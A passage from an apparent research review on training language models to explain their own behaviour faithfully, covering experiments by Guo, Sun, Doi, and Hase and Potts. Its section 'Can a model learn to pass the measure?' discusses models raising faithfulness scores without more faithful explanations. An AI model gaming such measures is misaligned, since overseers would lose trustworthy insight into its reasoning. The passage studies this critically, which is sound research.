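Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires training explanations that mostly agree with the model's current behaviour. When they regenerated the explanations at every step and made a fixed share of them wrong, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. But coupling also occurred when they trained on explanations from a Llama model whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although the match with Qwen's own behaviour fell to 69%. Higher learning rates strengthened the effect even as the model moved further from its training explanations. They acknowledge that their account of when coupling occurs is incomplete.

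They also deliberately changed the model's behaviour by teaching it answers to nonsense questions, about things such as "pseudoalloy microphases", without any explanations. During the same training, it learned to explain its answers to real questions. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions it was trained on, and 79.8% of its answers to nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training could predict this behaviour only at chance level. The model can't have copied these explanations from its training, because no explanation there described an answer to a nonsense question.

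Four further experiments mixed in ordinary training text, such as real conversations, unusually warm replies or direct refusals. Each mixture changed how the model behaved, and in all four the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

### Can a model learn to pass the measure?

Training a model to score well on a measure of faithfulness may raise its score without improving its explanations. Earlier, Hsia and colleagues raised completeness scores without changing a model's predictions or highlights for full texts.

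*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), part of Sun's doctoral thesis, trained models towards one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and scored them on others. The method samples several chains of thought per question, scores them with the chosen measure, and trains the model to prefer the most faithful chain to the least faithful. Training towards a measure based on editing the input or the reasoning did not always improve scores on other measures of that kind. Gains carried over more reliably from a measure that checks whether the model's answer changes after it unlearns what a reasoning step states. However, Sun cites a finding that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also affect that measure's score substantially.

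G-TEx probably does not pass the word-insertion test by copying the input wholesale into its rationales, because human raters found the new rationales less redundant. Yuan and colleagues also trained on human rationales, not on the test, and selected models by BLEU. But the graph indicates only which words to mention, not how they affected the answer.

The objection applies more strongly to Doi and colleagues' work, because their targets and their test both depend on erasing words. They checked whether the larger model had just memorized a fixed list of words. After attribution training on Sentiment140, its successful explanations named words such as "hate" and "love" for posts, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This rules out a fixed list, but the model could still have been choosing words that anyone would associate with the label, which requires no knowledge of its own behaviour.

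Their scores could also rise if a model became less stable, so that erasing almost any word changed its label. Attribution training lowered accuracy on AG News from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. Instability is unlikely to explain the results on Sentiment140, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80.4% while its attribution score more than doubled. Erasing random words before and after training would show how much instability contributed to the other results.

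Hase and Potts use a score that penalizes false claims, which discourages a model from blaming the cue every time. They also mixed the model's answers to the altered questions into the training data to keep its behaviour stable. In the tests with cues, a simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. However, the model may still be inferring influences as an outside observer would. If a hint favours a plainly wrong option and the model chose that option, any knowledgeable observer would suspect the hint. The failure on cues that argue against an option also suggests that the model learned to report certain influences, not to examine its own decisions in general.

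Guo and colleagues tested whether the current model's behaviour had just become easier to predict. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3 8B to explain the current model, using that model's own behaviour and explanations. The copy was right in 78.5% of cases, while the current model was right about itself in about 88%, so predictability alone did not explain its accuracy. The current model also did well both when its answer would change and when it wouldn't, so it was not always giving the same reply.

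They also looked inside the model. They copied internal activations from one prompt, the source, into another, the target, and measured how far the output moved towards the source's:

shift = (output after copying − target's output) / (source's output − target's output)

They did this at many positions in the network, once when the model answered a question and once when it explained that answer. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 after training without the second term of the loss and 0.20 before any training. Answers and explanations therefore seem to share much of their computation. The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which is what the explanation has to predict. For that answer, the shifts were correlated only when the source prompt was one where removing the hint changes the answer and the target prompt was one where it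 doesn't.

This is the strongest of the four cases, but it covers only a narrow kind of explanation. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one type of cue, with replies in a fixed form. They claim only that a model can describe its own behaviour, not that it has full access to its computation. Such a reply could still reveal a shortcut that a fluent rationale leaves out, if someone thought to ask about it.
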